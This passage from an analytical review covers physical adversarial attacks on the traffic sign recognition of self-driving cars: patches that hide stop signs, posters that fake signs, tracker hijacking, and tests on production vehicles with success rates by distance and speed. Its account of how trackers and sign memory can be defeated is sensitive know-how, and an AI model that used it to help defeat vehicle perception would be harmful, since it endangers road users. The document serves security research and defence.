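| 15–20 m | 44% | 99% | 87% | 100% | 96% |
| 20–25 m | 32% | 97% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 17% | 81% | 62% | 100% | 97% |

YOLOv11's average was 81%, but the figure fell to 41% at 20–25 m. Light mattered here too. Over all distances and angles, the attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. In a digital comparison, the 2019 poster still fooled YOLOv3 in 98.6% of cases, but it fooled each of seven other detectors in at most 20.4%.

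The new poster's range is less surprising if the poster shares real features with a stop sign, since a detector has learned to recognise those features at many sizes. An attack that hides a sign must suppress the same features, so these rates do not apply to hiding attacks.

For those, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give success by distance in *AdROD*. They fixed a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road, using the method of Wang and colleagues, and drove towards it from 20 m away. The results for a small YOLO model without a defence were as follows.

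| Distance | Frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 12–20 m | 0% |
| 8–12 m | 78% |
| 4–8 m | 100% |
| 1–4 m | 46% |

Wu and colleagues explain that the pattern failed beyond 12 m because the camera could not record enough of it, and at close range because the optimisation had included few close-ups. The Illinois group had predicted in 2017 that a pattern would work only within a band of distances, but this band is much wider than the metre or so that a fragile pattern might cover. At 20 km/h, a car takes about 1.4 seconds to drive from 12 m to 4 m.

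In a third party's separate test at that speed, two versions of the patch succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames. The published rates, with and without defences, are consistent with totals of 29 and 32 frames. At ten frames a second, those frames would cover only 16 to 18 m of an approach, possibly the last part.

Other recent hiding attacks reached farther. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a printed stop sign made with the ShapeShifter attack, using a test vehicle that approached it from 50 m. The sign fooled the study's detector at 25 m and 20 m. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which describes a patch that becomes active only when triggered, found that success decreased as the camera moved away.

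Viewing angle now looks like a smaller problem for attackers than distance. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) tested a patch that suppresses the detection of nearby objects. The patch kept working when tilted up to 40° sideways or up and down, but failed when rotated more than 20° within its own plane, like a crooked picture on a wall. A forward camera seldom sees a roadside sign at more extreme angles than these.

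The distance at which a pattern works remains harder to predict. Wang and colleagues' patterns worked best beyond 20 m, while the patch that Wu and colleagues made by the same method had no effect beyond 12 m. The teams used different cameras and detectors, and either difference could change the range at which a pattern works. An attacker who tests a sign with one camera therefore cannot be sure at what distances it will work against another, and a carmaker cannot assume that the vulnerable distances will always be short or always be long.

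## Since 2019: votes over frames, tracking and tests on production cars

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues proposed a rolling majority vote over recent frames but never ran one. Cars usually combine frames in other ways. Since 2019, researchers have tested how well combining frames protects against adversarial examples, first on recorded video and in simulation, then on production cars.

### When a vote helps

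Suppose a detector misses a sign in each frame with probability $q$, and a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. A vote over an odd number $n$ of frames fails if the detector misses the sign in more than half of them. The probability of this is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

The 2018 outdoor tests suggest realistic values for $q$, from 18.9% for the stickers against Faster R-CNN to 63.5% for the same stickers against YOLO.

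| Chance of a miss in one frame | Vote over 5 frames fails | Vote over 11 frames fails |
|---|---|---|
| 18.9% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 63.5% | 74.1% | 82.5% |

The turning point is one half, however many frames the system counts. Going from $2m-1$ frames to $2m+1$ can change the result only if a single frame decided the shorter vote, and the probability of failure changes by

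$$P_{2m+1} - P_{2m-1} = \binom{2m-1}{m}\, q^m (1-q)^m\, (2q-1)$$

Extra frames help only when $q$ is below one half, because the factor $2q-1$ is then negative. Above one half it is positive, and they hurt. At $q = 0.4$, the vote still needs about 65 frames to reduce its failure rate to 5%. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 29 m while collecting them at 30 frames a second.

### Why the first sighting matters more than the share of misses

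Real misses come in long runs rather than independently, because a pattern hides a sign at some distances and fails at others. At 30 miles an hour and 30 frames a second, an eleven-frame window spans about 5 m of road. The vote is still correct after five misses in a row, or roughly 2 m. In a longer run the misses outnumber the detections, and the vote stays wrong until the car has left that stretch of road and detected the sign in six more frames.

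For safety, the car has to detect the sign while it can still stop. At speed $v$ and with constant braking $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking gently from 30 miles an hour (13.4 m/s), at 3.5 m/s², stops in about 26 m. Each half second before the brakes act adds another 6.7 m.

A count of missed frames by distance gives the same 50% score to two patterns that each hide a sign for half of a 50 m approach, even if they affect braking differently. If a pattern works from 50 m to 25 m, the car first detects the sign when it is already too close for a gentle stop. If it works only within 25 m, the car has nearly two seconds to detect the sign and begin braking.

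In roadside measurements by Wang and colleagues, the 2022 attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in fewer than half the frames overall. Voting over frames should help at that rate, but the attack also delayed the first reliable detection. YOLOv5 found the clean sign in 89% of frames at 25–30 m and reached about the same rate for the altered sign only at 20–25 m. That small delay could matter for a car that needs 26 m to stop, but not for one that can stop in 15 m.

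Frames taken from the same distance tend to share the same error, so a second model may be a better check than more frames. In the 2026 road test by Chen and colleagues, a ShapeShifter sign fooled the detector, but a second network in the same car, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, still found the sign. The disagreement exposed the attack. However, the printed pattern targeted only the detector, and an attacker who knew about the second network could try to fool both.

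### How a tracker confirms and keeps an object

Self-driving systems normally pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, a program that links the boxes belonging to one object across frames. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, were the first to study attacks on a detector and tracker together. They are a different group from the one behind the 2022 attack on speed limit signs. The tracker they studied repeats three steps for every frame:

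1. Predict where each known object should now appear, using its last position and estimated velocity.
2. Match the detector's new boxes to these predictions according to how much they overlap.
3. Correct each object's position and velocity using the box that matched it.

Two settings determine which objects the rest of the car's software receives. The tracker adds an object only after the detector has found it in $H$ consecutive frames, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes an object only after $R$ consecutive frames without a matching box, so that brief misses don't remove it. Jia and colleagues used values from earlier research, setting $H$ to 0.2 seconds and $R$ to 2 seconds, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

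They concluded that an attack must fool the detector in more than 98% of frames to erase an object, because one detection within the two seconds restarts the count. They wrote that no existing attack had come close. But the ShapeShifter drives of 2018 had exceeded that rate, although only at low speed in a car park.

The 98% requirement also applies only to objects the tracker is already following. To keep a sign from being tracked in the first place, a pattern only has to prevent six detections in a row. If misses were independent, a pattern that hid the sign in 63.5% of frames would do this for 60 frames about 92% of the time, and one that hid it in 40% of frames would do so about 30% of the time. Tracking therefore protects well against a pattern that starts to work only close up, but much less against one that already works at the distance where the detector would first have found the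 sign.

Many systems also delete objects sooner. Wang and colleagues list settings of $H = 4$ and $R = 6$ for Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and $H = 3$ and $R = 5$ for Autoware, an open-source system. With these settings, the systems delete a sign after five or six misses in a row.

Even two seconds may be too short for a stop sign, because braking gently from 30 miles an hour takes 3.8 seconds. If a pattern began to hide the sign just as the car started to brake, the tracker would delete the sign two seconds later, with the car still moving at 14 miles an hour and about 6 m short of its stopping point. The car would finish the stop only if another part of the software had stored the reason for braking.

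Jia and colleagues also found a way to exploit the tracker's error correction, which they called tracker hijacking. The pattern makes the detector miss an object's real box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the same object and estimates that the object is moving sideways. When the detector recovers, the real box no longer matches the prediction, so the tracker treats it as a new object and does not track it for $H$ frames. Meanwhile, the false track can keep drifting for another $R$ frames.

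On 20 video clips, hijacking took two to three attacked frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. The researchers altered the recordings digitally, and their targets were vehicles rather than signs. A stop sign would be a poor target because the tracker would accept the real sign again after six frames, in which a car going 30 miles an hour travels 2.7 m. *ControlLoc* (2024) extended hijacking to printed patches and reports an average success rate of 77.5% in physical tests, including some with real vehicles.

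### From missed frames to missed stops

Whether a car runs a stop sign depends on its tracker, planner and brakes as well as its detector. Wang and colleagues tested these parts together in 2023 by combining their roadside recordings with a driving simulator. The simulator randomly discarded detections at the rate the team had measured for each distance. The simulated car had a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The car approached the sign ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

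None of the five tested combinations of an earlier attack and a detector made the car cross the stop line. Four of the five had hidden the sign in 41% to 71% of frames, averaged over distance. At 71%, a majority vote over eleven frames would usually miss the sign, but the car still detected it early enough to stop. With the 2019 pattern, for example, YOLOv3 found the sign in 90% of frames at 15–20 m, and the car needed only about 15 m to stop from 30 miles an hour.

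That stopping distance implies hard braking, at 6 m/s². When Wang and colleagues let a car travelling at 35 miles an hour brake more gently, at 3.4 m/s², the 2022 attack made it run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, both rates were zero. The earlier attacks were therefore harmless in these simulations partly because the car could brake hard at the last moment.

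Wang and colleagues' own patterns, which they optimised for the distances where detection affects braking, did much better. The table shows how often the simulated car ran the stop sign. Dashes mark speeds they left out because the car did not always stop for an unaltered sign.

| Attack with their changes | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack, on YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| 2022 attack, on YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
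| 2022 attack, on YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

On both newer detectors, a faster car was easier to fool because it has to detect the sign from farther away, where these patterns worked best. At 25 miles an hour, the attack on YOLOv5 failed in every run until the researchers added a penalty for fine detail, which raised its success rate to 10%.

The simulation treated frames at similar distances as independent, which probably distorts the rates. A tracker deletes a sign after a run of misses, and long runs are more common when misses cluster. A weak attack might therefore work better on a real road than in the simulator, while a strong attack might work worse because clustered detections would give the tracker enough consecutive frames to confirm the sign.

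Earlier attacks on other objects did affect the simulated car. A T-shirt pattern designed to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in about 47% of runs on average, and in about 82% after Wang and colleagues applied their changes.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Carmakers do not publish their detectors, so an attack on a production car has to transfer from another model. Jia and colleagues reported such a transfer in 2022, using a 2021 car that could read only speed limit signs. They used YOLOv5 to compute two patterns for a 40 km/h sign, one to hide the sign and one to make the detector mislabel it. The car normally showed the limit on its screen after passing a sign, but it did not show "40" after passing either altered version. They did not name the car, and they tried each attack only once.

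Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Ningfei Wang also led the 2023 simulations. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they listed five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which one they had not tested.

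Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one car did both), which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They tried six patterns on each, computing each of the 2018, 2019 and 2022 hiding attacks once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN. They had to rebuild all three attacks because none had public code. Under the original conditions, their versions of the 2018 and 2022 attacks performed about as well as reported, and their version of the 2019 attack performed better.

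The researchers drove towards each sign at 5 miles an hour from about 50 m away, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the right sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The test did not measure whether the car braked.

The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of function and pattern. The 2018 attack computed on Faster R-CNN and the 2019 attack computed on YOLOv5 each succeeded in all three runs against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both types of sign. The 2022 attack did not hide a sign from any of the four cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

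Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since a pattern that worked half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues argued that a few more runs would probably not have changed the results, because each combination had given the same result every time, but three runs are too few to establish that. Their 84 failures in 90 runs with altered signs are much better evidence that these attacks seldom transfer to such cars.

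They estimated that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### A memory tied to a place

The researchers suspected that some of the cars were storing signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and drove past the spot 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, in every run and after every delay.

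Ordinary trackers keep a lost object for three seconds at most. These cars evidently stored the sign's type and location until they had passed it, a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Unlike in a majority vote, a single detection can outweigh any number of later misses. A hiding attack therefore has to work throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to fool the detector only once.

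Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let $d$ be the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the time it needs to memorise a sign. The approach then contains $d/(vt)$ chances to memorise it. If researchers divide the approach into $n$ equal stretches and an attack succeeds in a share $f_i$ of the frames in stretch $i$, the predicted success rates for hiding a sign and for faking one are

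$$S_{hide} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\qquad S_{fake} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

If an attack had an independent 50% chance of succeeding in each of five frames, it would hide a real sign in all five 3% of the time and make the detector report a fake sign in at least one 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 m away. They averaged the predictions over speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour and memorising times of up to one second.

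| Attack | Frames hidden, attacked detector | Predicted success with memory | Frames hidden, six other detectors | Predicted success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it is weak over just one range of distances. The 2022 attack hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 m but in only 3% at 15–20 m, where a car with such a memory would almost certainly have stored the sign. Oddly, the 2018 and 2022 attacks have higher predicted success on detectors they did not target. Those figures are averages over six detectors, and one or two detectors that missed the sign at nearly every distance may have raised them.

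The formula is only an approximation, because it uses the share of missed frames in a stretch as the probability that the car fails to memorise the sign there. An attack that hid the sign in half the frames would almost never succeed if the car could memorise a sign after detecting it in one frame, but it might succeed nearly every time if the car had to detect the sign in many consecutive frames.

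The formula also depends on speed, so the results of the tests at 5 miles an hour call for caution. If a car took one second to memorise a sign, it would have about 22 chances to do so during a 50 m approach at that speed, but only about four at 30 miles an hour. A pattern with a 90% chance of preventing memorisation each time would hide the sign in about 10% of approaches at 5 miles an hour and 66% at 30. Some patterns that failed in the parking structure might therefore have worked at normal speed.

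Memory also explains less of the low success rate than Wang and colleagues suggest. The one car without a lasting memory recognised only stop signs, and all six patterns failed on it. Both successful patterns worked on a car that kept detected signs in memory for at least a minute, so they must have prevented detection throughout the approach. Poor transfer between detectors was probably the bigger obstacle.

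### Fake signs after 2024

When a car remembers signs it has already detected, real signs are harder to hide, but fake ones are more dangerous. Counted by frames, the 2019 hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the fake-sign poster from the same paper when each was tested on the detector it was designed for. With memory included, the predicted success rates are 45% for hiding and 88% for the poster. On other detectors, they are 12% and 64%.

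Memory also reduces the value of a pattern that works at every distance. Wang and colleagues added the 2019 poster's separate patterns for near and far views to the 2018 attack and found that average success per frame rose from below 70% to above 80%, but predicted success with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

Tests on two production cars in 2025 fit this prediction. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* describes posters designed to look like ordinary street art or advertising. One poster made one car display a 5 km/h speed limit, and another made the other car display a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers drove past each arrangement ten times while a passenger watched the display, and the attack succeeded in 97% of all passes. They cleared the car's memory between passes so that an earlier success could not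 carry over.

Making a car stop is harder than making it display a sign. In a simulation from the same paper, a new stop-sign poster made the car stop in all ten runs, but the 2019 poster never did. According to the paper, this was mainly because the older poster took effect only from about 15 m away, too late to influence the car. One detection may be enough for a car to remember a sign, but it must still come early enough for the car to act on it.

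*Dynamic Deception* (2026) reports a similar gap for patches printed on pedestrians' T-shirts to make a car detect a stop sign. In several tests, the model labelled the pedestrians as stop signs at a high rate, but the car did not stop. The researchers left the reason to future work.
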